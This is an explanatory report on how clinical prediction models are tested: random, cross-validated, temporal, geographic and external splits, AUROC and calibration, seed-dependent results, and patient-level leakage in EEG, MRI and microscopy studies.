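# How clinical AI models are tested: random, cross-validated, temporal, geographic and external data splits

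## What question does each kind of test set answer?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient and returns the probability that the patient has a disease now or will suffer some event later. Doctors use such models to help decide whom to refer, monitor or treat. The models range from short equations to neural networks that read X-rays. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 alone. Researchers judge a model by running it on patients whose outcomes they already know and comparing its predictions with what happened. The meaning of the resulting score depends largely on which patients they pick. Medical statistics and machine learning have developed different ways of picking them and different terms for the result.

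### A model for bleeding trauma patients

CRASH-2 was a clinical trial in patients who had, or were at risk of, serious bleeding after an injury. Researchers used data from 20,127 of its patients, from 274 hospitals in 40 countries, to build a model that predicts the probability that a patient will die in hospital within four weeks of the injury. In the trial, 15% did. The model's inputs include the patient's age, blood pressure, heart rate and consciousness score, along with the type of injury and the time since it happened. *Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis* (Moons, Altman and colleagues, 2015), the long companion to the TRIPOD reporting guideline, reprints the study's abstract as an example of good reporting.

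A hospital that took part in the trial may want to know whether the model works on patients who arrive this month, or on those who arrive next year, when treatment may have improved and fewer people die of the same injuries. A hospital that did not take part needs to know whether the model works there, since its patients, equipment and record-keeping may all differ. A model can do well on this month's patients at a participating hospital and badly in the other two cases. The CRASH-2 researchers also tested their model on 14,220 selected patients from a mostly British trauma registry, 12% of whom died, and it still distinguished well between the patients who died and those who survived. This result is good evidence about British trauma patients of that period, but weaker evidence about other patients.

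Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, gives the rule that a test should imitate the model's intended use. For a model meant to improve care in a single hospital, two further groups of patients from that hospital may be enough. If the underlying process changes over time, the test patients should come from a later period than the development patients, with a gap as long as the model will run without an update.

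The intended use also affects how to interpret a bad result. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, which uses data from a Dutch registry of heart valve implantations, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish two situations. If a model will be used only in the population it came from, poor scores on unusual outside patients may be tolerable, especially if software flags such patients. If the outside hospital wants to adopt the model, those patients are part of the population the model would be used on, so the poor scores count in full.

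### Development data, tuning set and test set

A fitting algorithm works out the numbers inside a model, such as the weight on age. Researchers, usually with the help of software, choose the model's settings, such as the number of hidden units in a neural network. The *development data* are all the data used for either task, and the *tuning set* is the part used to compare settings. The *test set* is used only to measure performance. Camacho describes a common mistake in which researchers pick the most promising predictors using the whole dataset and only then split it, so the test patients have already influenced the model. This is an example of *leakage*, in which information about the test set reaches the model, or the people building it, before the test.

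Machine learning papers usually call the tuning set the "validation set". *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1996 textbook by the statistician Brian Ripley that defined training, validation and test sets this way. In medical statistics, validating a model means measuring its performance once it is finished, which machine learning calls testing. So a "validation" score may come from patients whose data were used to choose the model or from patients whose data were not, and scores of the first kind tend to be higher.

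As an example of the confusion, Walston and colleagues cite a well-known 2016 paper in the journal JAMA on detecting diabetic eye disease. It used the terms "tuning set" and "validation set" for what a team that later tried to reproduce the study called the "validation set" and "test set". In *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) read 201 papers on deep learning for medical images and found that 118 used the word for tuning alone, 74 for testing alone, and 9 for both. The share using it for tuning alone, rather than in the medical sense of testing, was about the same in medical journals (59%) and other journals (58%), so a reader can't infer the meaning from where a paper appeared.

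Some statisticians also dislike the word "validation" because it suggests that a model has passed. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that patients and measurements vary between places and change over time, so one good result shows only how a model performed in one place at one time. The updated TRIPOD guideline, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), mostly replaces "validation" with "evaluation". From here on, this report uses "validation" only in the fixed phrases "internal validation", "external validation" and "cross-validation".

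### What the scores measure

The most common score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which statisticians also call the c statistic. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. With only a few patients, one can work it out by counting.

In an invented example, a model predicts the risk of death for six trauma patients. The two who died had predicted risks of 60% and 25%, and the four who survived had risks of 40%, 15%, 10% and 5%. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor makes eight pairs. The patient who died had the higher risk in every pair except the one with risks of 25% and 40%, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A tie would count as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

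The AUROC depends only on the order of the risks. Halving all six risks leaves it at 0.875 but lowers the number of deaths the model predicts, which is the sum of the risks, from 1.55 to about 0.8. Two of the patients died. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should die. Six patients are far too few to check this. With enough patients, researchers plot observed rates against predicted risks and report summary numbers such as the calibration slope. The slope is ideally 1, and it falls below 1 when the high risks are too high and the low risks too low.

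A model's calibration can worsen without a matching decline in its discrimination. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed that the model increasingly overestimated risk.

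A hospital usually needs a threshold to act on a model's predictions. At a threshold of 20%, the model flags three of the six patients, the two who died and the survivor with a predicted risk of 40%. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the outcome who are flagged, here 2 of 2. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the outcome who are not flagged, here 3 of 4. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 2 of 3. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against one minus specificity as the threshold changes, and it equals the result of the pair count.

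If we replace each survivor with ten identical ones, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same. But the model now flags ten survivors along with the two patients who died, so the positive predictive value falls from 67% to 17%. A positive predictive value measured where the outcome is common will therefore be too high for a hospital where it is rare. Outcome rates often differ between hospitals. In a study of ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues cite, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other hospitals.

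A rare outcome also makes the AUROC vary more from one test set to another. Camacho simulated ten test sets of 1,000 cases each for the same classifier. The AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.86 when 30% of cases had the outcome, and from 0.77 to 0.89 when 1% did.

### The TRIPOD ladder of designs

In 2015 Moons and colleagues sorted studies of prediction models into six types, by which data were used to build the model and which to test it. In their guide to model evaluation, Collins and colleagues revised the scheme to seven types, A to G, adding a design that holds out whole hospitals in turn. The trauma data can illustrate all seven.

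Type A measures *apparent performance*. Researchers build the model on all the patients and score it on the same patients. Collins and colleagues show how misleading this score can be by fitting a model of trauma death to samples of the CRASH-2 data, using four real predictors and ten noise predictors. In small samples, the apparent AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, while a model built on all 20,207 patients scored 0.815. The average amount by which apparent performance exceeds true performance is called *optimism*, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

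Type B, *resampling*, uses every patient to build the final model. The researchers then repeat the whole building process on altered versions of the dataset to estimate how the model would do on new patients like these. *K-fold cross-validation* divides the data into k parts, holds out each part once and averages the k results. The *bootstrap* draws new samples of patients from the dataset at random, with repeats allowed. Type C, *internal-external cross-validation*, also holds out each part in turn, but each part is a whole hospital, region or study.

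Types D and E set some of the data aside for testing. A *random split* (D) selects the test patients by chance, while a non-random split (E) selects them by date or place. A *temporal split* develops the model on earlier patients and tests it on later ones, and a *geographic split* develops it on some hospitals, regions or countries and tests it on others. In both types, the test applies to one particular model, built on only part of the data.

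The last two types, F and G, use a second dataset. In F, the people who build the model also test it on separate data in the same study, as the CRASH-2 researchers did with the British registry. In G, someone tests an existing model on other data.

| Design | What the test holds out | Claim it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Apparent performance | Nothing | How closely the model fits the patients who shaped it | Performance on new patients, unless the dataset is very large and the model simple |
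| B. Resampling | A different part or redraw each time | Expected performance on new patients from the same population | Performance at other hospitals or in later years |
| C. Internal-external cross-validation | Each hospital, region or study in turn | How far performance varies between the sites in the dataset | Performance at sites unlike any of these, or in later years |
| D. Random split | A random share of patients | Performance of one model on similar patients from the same source and period | Performance elsewhere or later; a precise estimate if the test set is small |
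| E. Temporal split | Patients from a later period | Performance across that gap in time, at the same sites | Performance at other hospitals, or after further changes in care |
| E. Geographic split | Some of the hospitals, regions or countries | Performance at the held-out places | Performance at places unlike them, or in later years |
| F. Separate dataset, same study | All of a second dataset | Performance of the new model in that second population | Performance in other populations |
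| G. Existing model, new data | All of the new data | Performance in the population and period of the test | Performance in other populations, or in the future |

Careful resampling of a large, representative dataset can show more about how a model will perform on the intended patients than a test on a small external dataset chosen for convenience. The ladder is therefore not a ranking with G as the best. Collins and colleagues say that an immediate external test may be unnecessary when the original dataset is large and representative and the resampling is done carefully.

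Experts have also changed their views on particular types of split. In 2015, Moons and colleagues called the non-random split a stronger design than the random one because its two parts differ by more than chance. In 2024, Collins and colleagues advised against both in most cases when building a model, because both leave the model less data to learn from. They allow exceptions for very large datasets and for models that take too much computation to rebuild many times. These exceptions cover much of deep learning.

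### Internal or external?

*Internal validation* measures a model's performance on data from the same source as the development data, by splitting or resampling. *External validation* measures a finished model's performance on data from a different source. It mostly tests reproducibility if the external data resemble the development data. If they differ, it tests transportability, meaning how well the model performs in a different population or setting.

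A random split is internal under all of these definitions, although Moons and colleagues complain that researchers often present it as external. There is less agreement about splits by date or hospital. Moons and colleagues call them arguably external, or something between internal and external. Walston and colleagues classify temporal and geographic test sets as external but note that the temporal kind is disputed. Van Calster and colleagues also count testing at a later time or another location as external, whereas Collins and colleagues call a split by time or place internal.

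Ben Van Calster and Maarten van Smeden co-wrote both of the last two papers, so the two hardly represent opposing camps. Much of the difference comes from what each paper uses the labels to describe. Collins and colleagues use "internal" for dividing one dataset while the model is being built, and they also use "external" for testing an existing model on patients from a later period or another centre. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction. They don't count a subset of one dataset as an external test, even if nobody used it during training and tuning.

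The rest of this report uses the terms that way. A temporal or geographic split of a single dataset counts as internal, but the report always identifies it as temporal or geographic because it tests something different from a random split. "External" means that a finished model was tested on data from another source. Data a hospital gathers after the model is finished count as another source, even if the hospital also supplied the development data.

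## What does a single random split measure?

In an invented example, a trauma centre has records of 200 injured patients, 30 of whom died. Its researchers want to build a model that predicts death and test how well it works, so they randomly split the records into development data and a test set.

### From dataset to score

Researchers first choose the proportions. A 70:30 split of 200 patients leaves 140 for development and 60 for testing. More development patients usually make a better model and more test patients give a more precise score, so no ratio is right for every dataset.

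If the patients were assigned purely at random, the test set would contain between 5 and 13 deaths in about 95% of splits, and each extra death in the test set would leave one fewer for developing the model. To avoid this, the researchers can *stratify* the split by dividing the patients who died and the survivors separately, in the same proportions. The development data then contain 21 deaths and the test set 9. When the outcome is a quantity, researchers can group its values into bands and split each band in the same way. *Spending our Data*, a textbook chapter that uses house prices as its example, divides the houses into four equal groups by price and splits each group 80:20.

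The computer makes the random assignment from a starting number called the *seed*. The same seed reproduces the same split, so researchers should fix it in advance and report it. They should also keep all of a patient's scans and visits together, so that the same person doesn't end up in both the training and test sets.

Next, the researchers prepare the data. They fill in missing values, put measurements on a common scale and often pick the most promising predictors. Anything they learn from patients in these steps has to come from the 140 development patients. To centre blood pressure, for instance, they calculate the average from the 140 and subtract it from every patient's readings, including those of the other 60. Adjustments that use only a patient's own data, such as centring a heart-rate trace on its own average, are safe because, as Camacho points out, they would work the same way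 on a new patient.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, constructed datasets to show what happens when predictors are selected or scaled using all the data before it is split. One dataset had 60 cases and 10,000 predictors that were pure noise, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Selecting predictors on all 60 cases before cross-validation gave an accuracy of 93.3%, while selecting them separately within each development part gave 51.7%. Scaling usually does less damage because it ignores the outcomes, but in another dataset, made of four batches that differed strongly, scaling on all the data raised measured accuracy from 82.5% to 88.3%.

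Finally, the researchers run the finished model once on the 60 test patients and report the score with its uncertainty. If they change the model because they dislike the score and then test it again, they are using the 60 patients as a tuning set.

### More patients like these

The score estimates how well this particular model would do on more patients from the same source and period. Because the data are divided at random, the two parts share the same hospitals, equipment, treatment habits and gaps. Camacho mentions genomic models built mostly on data from people of European ancestry. A random split reproduces that imbalance in the test set, so a good score is little evidence of how well the model would do for people of other ancestries. For a similar reason, Collins and colleagues object to calling the two parts "independent".

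After the test, many researchers refit the model on all 200 patients. Harrell (2017), in *Split-Sample Model Validation*, considers this wise but notes that nobody has tested the final model. The reported score comes from a model trained on fewer patients, so it will tend to slightly understate the final model's performance.

### The trauma simulation

Collins and colleagues also tried random splits in their simulation with the CRASH-2 trauma data, which included 3,089 deaths. They drew samples of 200 to 10,000 patients, with 500 repeats, and put 70% of each sample in the development data and 30% in the test set. Each time they fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with the same 14 predictors, ten of which were noise. They compared the model's AUROC in each part with 0.815, the AUROC of the model built on all the patients.

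A sample of 200 has only about 21 deaths in its development part, too few for 14 predictors. In small samples like this, the AUROC on the test set was much lower than the inflated AUROC on the development data. It averaged below 0.815 and varied widely from split to split. Part of that shortfall is real, since a model built on 140 patients is worse than one built on 20,207. But a researcher who has made only one split can't tell a bad model from an unlucky test set. Reducing the test set to 10% of the sample made the test scores vary even more.

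As the samples grew, the development and test scores moved closer together, and in very large samples the difference was negligible.

### Working out the noise by hand

Much of this variation comes from the small number of test patients, and one can estimate that part with a formula from Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. It gives the *standard error* of the AUROC, which is roughly the typical distance between a model's score on one test set and its score on an unlimited number of similar patients. If A is the AUROC, n₁ the number of patients with the outcome and n₀ the number without it, then

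SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

Q₁ is the chance that two random patients with the outcome both get a higher predicted risk than one random patient without it. Q₂ is the chance that one random patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than both of two random patients without it. The formula includes these terms because each patient appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

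For an AUROC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64. With the trauma centre's 9 deaths and 51 survivors, the top of the fraction is 0.16 + 8 × 0.0267 + 50 × 0.0711, or about 3.93. The bottom is 9 × 51, or 459. Dividing gives 0.00856, and the square root of that, 0.093, is the standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, here from 0.62 to 0.98, so the trauma centre's model could be poor or nearly perfect.

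A test set of 6,000 patients with 900 deaths has a standard error of 0.009, and the interval shrinks to 0.78 to 0.82. A hundred times as many patients make the score ten times as precise. When the outcome is rare, though, the number of patients who have it matters most. Expanding the small test set to 510 survivors, still with 9 deaths, only lowers the standard error from 0.093 to 0.089. Extra development data may improve the model, but as *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) explains, they do not reduce the noise from the test sample.

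In *Validation in prediction research*, Steyerberg criticises a leukaemia study whose model perfectly separated the 3 patients who relapsed from the 7 who didn't in a test set of 10. In his simulations, a model with a true AUROC of 0.80 also separated the groups perfectly in 15% of test sets of that size, and did worse than chance in another 5%. With 100 patients who had the outcome, 95% of the measured AUROCs fell between 0.75 and 0.85. He treats 100 such patients as the minimum for a meaningful test and prefers more.

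### Splitting again until the result pleases

The standard error describes one fixed model, but a new random seed changes the model as well as the test patients. An, Park and colleagues (*Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, 2021) split 258 patients with meningioma, a type of brain tumour, using 1,000 seeds. Their models were trained to distinguish high-grade from low-grade tumours on MRI scans. The test AUROC averaged 0.799, with a standard deviation of 0.045. One seed gave 0.667 and another 0.911.

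Suppose a researcher tries ten seeds and reports only the best result. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the reported AUROC will average about 0.87, although the method typically scores 0.80. If the standard deviation were 0.009, like the standard error for the 6,000-patient test set, reporting the best of ten would add only about 0.014 to the AUROC.

Harrell writes that disappointed researchers commonly ask for a "re-do" and sometimes don't mention that the published result was their third attempt. Collins and colleagues compare this to P hacking, in which researchers repeat an analysis until it reaches statistical significance. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) gives an example from outside prediction, in which a statistician finds that a drug has no effect, changes the seed, finds a significant effect and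 submits that result.

A lucky split can show up as a low cross-validated score in the development data, because an easy test set leaves the harder patients for development. In the meningioma data, the seed with a test AUROC of 0.911 had a cross-validated AUROC of only 0.709 in the development data. The seed with a test AUROC of 0.667 had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.882.

Hou, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Classification performance bias between training and test sets*, found the same trade-off with logistic regression on mammograms from 700 women who had an early form of breast cancer. The models predicted whether surgery would reveal invasive cancer. Across repeated splits, the test AUROC of one model ranged from 0.59 to 0.73. The ranking of the models also changed, and the best model from the team's earlier study no longer came first. The team had become suspicious because the test scores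 in that study were unexpectedly higher than the development scores. Such a gap is a reason to suspect that the test set was easier by chance, though it doesn't show that anyone tried several seeds.

### Should researchers split at all?

Steyerberg wants researchers to stop using random splits to test prediction models. When data are few, he argues, a split produces a worse model and still leaves too few patients to test it reliably. The bootstrap and cross-validation avoid this by using every patient for both development and testing. When data are plentiful, the model barely overfits, so its score on the development data is already about right and a test set adds almost nothing, though he grants that some may consider the split inefficient but harmless.

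Harrell considers splits unstable with fewer than about 20,000 patients, though this threshold is lower if the predictors are strong. He adds that a split tests only one of the models the method could produce. If the researchers used the data to choose the predictors, they might have chosen different ones with another split, and a single test score doesn't show this.

The case against splitting small datasets is strong, and the trauma and meningioma results both support it. For large datasets, the case depends on the model. Steyerberg's example of negligible overfitting has more than 100,000 patients with the outcome and fewer than 100 predictors. A deep neural network can have millions of adjustable weights, and it may fit even a large development dataset far better than it fits new patients. Researchers then need to test it on patients it has not learned from, and refitting it hundreds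 of times for a bootstrap may take too much computation. Collins and colleagues therefore make an exception for such models, though they want both the development and test sets to be very large.

Computing time is a weaker reason to rely on a single split when the dataset is small, because refitting is then fastest and a single split is least reliable. In *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Buturović (2026) compared ways of choosing a network's settings. Five-fold cross-validation needed about five times as many fits as a single fixed tuning set, but its scores were closer to the AUROC the final network achieved on separate test images. Its average error was 0.116 smaller with 100 chest X-rays for development and 0.012 smaller with 3,000. Buturović ran the whole study over several weeks on a home-built desktop computer with one graphics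 card.

A single split also lets researchers lock away a test set until the model is final, which protects against hidden tuning. Researchers who repeatedly cross-validate on all their data learn which choices work on those patients, and Hou and colleagues warn that this makes later scores too optimistic. Baygin and colleagues illustrate the effect with a constructed example of 50 candidate models whose true accuracy is about 86%. The model that did best on a shared test set of 200 cases scored 92% there but 86% on a locked set. Choosing the model by its test score inflated the result even though the data were never re-split. Even Harrell grants that a split has an advantage when another researcher holds the test set.

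A test set that stays with the model's developers offers less protection. As Camacho notes, it is independent only of the steps they take after the split. In the main analysis of *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026), the researchers fixed their final models and scored them only once on the held-out patients. But they had been able to see those patients' diagnoses during earlier development, so they describe the results as internal rather than confirmatory. For confirmation, they would want to apply the whole fixed procedure once to patients from a new hospital or period, or to patients recruited for the purpose.

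## What happens when the same patient is in both training and test data?

Each of the 200 trauma patients had a single record. In many medical datasets, one patient has many records, such as several admissions, images of both eyes, hundreds of slices from one scan, thousands of cells from one blood slide, or segments of a few seconds cut from a long recording. A *record-wise* split randomly assigns each record separately, so most patients end up in both the development data and the test set, while a *patient-wise* split randomly assigns patients and keeps each patient's records together. The two methods can give very different scores even when both split the data 80:20.

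### Recognising the patient instead of the disease

Suppose 20 people each record their voice 100 times. Ten of them have Parkinson's disease. Each person's voice is distinctive, but the disease has no effect on it. For each new recording, a very simple model finds the most similar recording in the development data and returns that speaker's diagnosis.

A record-wise 80:20 split puts about 80 of each speaker's recordings in the development data and about 20 in the test set. For each test recording, the most similar development recording nearly always comes from the same speaker, so the model returns the right diagnosis and its accuracy is close to 100%. A patient-wise split holds out all 400 recordings from four speakers, two with the disease and two without. The model now matches each test recording to one from a different speaker, who is as likely to have the disease as not, so its accuracy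 averages 50% over many such splits. The 50% figure is the relevant one because a clinic would use the model on people who don't have a diagnosis yet. Accuracy on a single split could still be far from 50% by chance, since the 400 test recordings come from only four people.

In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019), Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues took 22 people from a smartphone study, half of them with Parkinson's, who had each made at least 100 voice recordings. They shuffled the diagnoses between people, keeping one diagnosis per person, which removed any link between voice and disease. Under a record-wise split, where the same person's recordings can be in both training and test data, models trained on the shuffled diagnoses still had an AUROC of about 0.95. Models trained on the true diagnoses scored about the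 same, so their high score was no evidence that they could detect Parkinson's. In a finger-tapping task, models trained on the true diagnoses scored clearly better than those trained on shuffled ones, so they had picked up some of the disease as well as individual differences. With more people in the data, the scores for shuffled diagnoses fell because individuals became harder to tell apart.

### Brain recordings

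Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and researchers usually cut each recording into short segments. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of split on two published neural networks. One network was trained to distinguish people with Alzheimer's dementia from people who reported memory problems but had no measurable impairment. The other was trained to detect seizures in patients with epilepsy.

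Two studies made the same comparison. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on children with and without attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and on adults with and without Parkinson's. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (Geethapriya and Pattabiraman, 2026) tried six kinds of model on the same group of children. These included a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, which was given summaries of brain-wave power, and a convolutional neural network, which was given the raw signal.

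| Task and model | People | Accuracy, record-wise | Accuracy, patient-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, neural network (Brookshire and colleagues) | 98 | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Seizures, neural network (Brookshire and colleagues) | 14 | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| ADHD, random forest (Aggul) | 121 | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Parkinson's, random forest (Aggul) | 149 | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| ADHD, support vector machine (Geethapriya and Pattabiraman) | 121 | 90.0% | 65.6% |
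| ADHD, convolutional network (Geethapriya and Pattabiraman) | 121 | 75.2% | 72.7% |

Guessing would score 50% or slightly more in every row. Aggul's figures are balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The Alzheimer's network therefore fell from near-perfect accuracy to roughly chance. The seizure network's accuracy fell less. Each epilepsy patient had segments with and without a seizure, so recognising the patient did not reveal whether a segment contained one.

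The last row is the exception. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman conclude that summaries of brain-wave power are vulnerable to this leak but convolutional networks working on the raw signal are not. The first row is evidence against that as a general rule, since the Alzheimer's network was also convolutional and used the raw signal. A likelier explanation is that the small ADHD network never became good at recognising the children, since it reached only 75% even with the leak.

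A disease signal can be present even when the leak is large. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* describes a classifier that was trained on EEG data on depression, but only to tell people apart. Converting its identity predictions into those people's diagnoses gave an AUROC of 1.000. A model trained on the diagnoses still reached 0.939 on segments from unseen people, compared with 0.9996 under the record-wise split.

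Cutting recordings into more segments doesn't make the test more precise either. Aggul had 15,014 segments from the 121 children, but when it resampled the data by child, keeping each child's segments together, the best network's balanced accuracy of 73% had a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 80%.

Record-wise splits are common in published work. Brookshire and colleagues found that only 17 of 63 papers that applied deep learning to EEG clearly kept each person's data in either the training or the test set, not both. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 62 papers on smartphones and wearable sensors, 28 of which had split by record. The median error rate was 5.6% in those 28 papers and 13.0% in the papers that split by person. Other researchers cited the two groups about equally often.

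### Slices, cells and hidden duplicates

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to build a three-dimensional image of tissue such as the retina. Neighbouring slices are nearly identical, even in their noise. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022) checked the file names in a popular public collection of retinal images already divided into training and test sets. In version 2, 92% of the test images belonged to patients who also had images in the training set, so anyone who used the supplied split had a leak they did not introduce. Version 3 had no such overlap. A small network scored 91% on version 2 as supplied, but 67% after the images were divided by patient.

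The size of the effect varied. In another retinal collection of images from 45 people, dividing by patient instead of by image lowered accuracy from 90% to 60%. In breast tissue, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 93.5%. Tampu and colleagues suggest that cancer was easier to distinguish from healthy tissue, so the network gained less from training on other images from the same patient.

MRI slices cause the same problem. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to detect Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. According to the review *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, accuracy on one dataset was 94% when it was split by slice and 66% when it was split by person. Another team, in *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease*, tried to reproduce a published model with accuracies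 above 99%. They got anywhere near those figures only when they split by slice, which suggests that the original study may have done so too.

Glavaški and Velicki (2022), in *More slices, less truth*, trained a network to sort heart MRI slices from 45 patients into four disease groups. The error rate was 2.1% with randomly chosen test slices and 46.8% with slices from unseen patients. The second figure is rough, because the test set held only one patient per group. The more telling result is the network's 1.5% error rate at identifying which of the 45 patients a slice came from, which was lower than its error rate for disease in either test.

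In microscopy, each record is often a single cell. One public malaria collection has 27,558 cell images from about 200 slides. *MalariaNet* points out that researchers usually split it by cell, although every file name includes the slide's identifier. *EMFE* (2026) cites two malaria studies that tried splitting by cell and by patient. Splitting by patient lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 95.9% in one study and from 96.9% to 78.0% in the other.

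Public datasets may also contain the same record twice. Software can find exact copies by computing a short code, or hash, from each file's contents and looking for matches. *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification* (Al Tawil, Bin Sheeha and Aburub, 2026) reports 301 duplicates found this way among 3,541 heart recordings in a standard database. Exact hashing misses copies of an image that someone has resized, mirrored or saved again, so it works less well for collections that people have merged and reposted.

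Public brain tumour MRI data has a lot of this overlap. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) compared images pixel by pixel in the most widely used public collection and found that 28.8% of test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. Using patient identifiers recovered from an earlier release, they also found that 95.5% of the test images they could trace came from a patient with other images in the training set. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* reports that 79% of test images in version 2 of the Kaggle Brain Tumor MRI Dataset have a copy in the training set, usually mirrored or rotated.

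When Vangala and colleagues removed the near-duplicates from the test set, the average balanced accuracy of nine networks changed by less than one percentage point. This doesn't show that the overlap was harmless, because many of the remaining test images still came from patients the networks had trained on. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* grouped the data by patient, which lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 7.8 points. In *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the test set fixed and replaced some training images with near-duplicates of test images, without changing the total number. This raised accuracy by 2.6 points.

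Searching for duplicates is a poor substitute for patient identifiers. When Huang and colleagues tested their search on a dataset with known identities, it found only 5.8% of the pairs of slices that came from the same patient.

### Does a patient-wise split match clinical use?

Saeb and colleagues argue that a test should imitate the model's intended use. A diagnostic model will be used on new people, so it should be tested on people who weren't in its training data. They supported this with a simulation in which they trained models on groups of 4 to 32 people, with 100 records per person. Because the data were artificial, they could generate ten more people and measure the true error on them. The patient-wise estimate was close to the true error, while the record-wise estimate was much too low, especially when there were few people.

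Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, who reviewed that paper for the journal, responded to it in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), which also contains a reply from Saeb and colleagues. Little objects on two grounds.

Little's first objection is that a patient-wise split can underestimate performance. The usual theory of cross-validation assumes that development and test records come from the same distribution. If each person's records cluster around that person's own values, holding out a person removes a whole cluster from the development data, and the model can't be expected to predict a pattern it wasn't trained on. Little also disputes that a record-wise split makes the development and test data statistically dependent. In voice recordings from people with Parkinson's, he found almost no correlation between consecutive recordings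 from the same person.

Little's second objection is that a patient-wise split doesn't remove confounding, where a model relies on something that merely accompanies the disease. Suppose all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients. A model that detects age will pass a patient-wise test, and readers may trust it more because the researchers split the data by patient. He would run both kinds of split, treat a large gap between the results as a warning, and then look for the confounder.

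Saeb and colleagues reply that every new patient is an unseen cluster, so the model's task is to predict for unseen clusters. They say that under a record-wise split, a model could appear to diagnose Parkinson's from nose length. They concede that a patient-wise score can still be too high if researchers keep adjusting the model after seeing results on the same people. Varoquaux agrees with them that the intended use should decide the split, and he agrees with Little that changing the split measures a confounder without removing it. He also advises against holding out one person at a time, because such small test sets give unreliable scores.

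Later evidence mostly favours Saeb and colleagues on the first point. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that their patient-wise models underfitted, meaning they missed part of the real pattern, but underfitting can't explain an AUROC of 0.95 on shuffled diagnoses.

In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) used the voice recordings from Little's example, 5,875 of them from 42 people, to predict how severe each person's Parkinson's was. They measured R², the share of the variation in severity that a model explains, which is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and negative for one that does worse. R² was 0.105 under a record-wise split and −0.037 under a patient-wise one, so the model was no better than guessing the average for a new patient. In a second voice dataset, with 32 people, changing only the split from record-wise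 to patient-wise lowered the AUROC for detecting Parkinson's from 0.892 to 0.693.

Little correctly argues that a model may do badly on held-out people because it has learned from too few people. But a new patient at a clinic would get the same bad predictions, so the low score is accurate, and the remedy is to recruit more people. He is also right to warn about confounding, which no way of dividing patients within one dataset can fully address.

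### When one person belongs on both sides

Some devices are meant to be tuned to their wearer. A clinic might record a patient's seizures for a week, have an expert label them and train a detector for that patient alone. Splitting by record is right for such a detector, because it has to work on the same person's later recordings, and holding the person out would not test that.

Even when the same patient is in both training and test data, the records should not be split at random. Saeb and colleagues recommend dividing each person's records by time, because a random split lets the model use later recordings to predict earlier ones. Neighbouring segments may also share part of the signal, as in Aggul's data, where each two-second segment overlapped the next by half.

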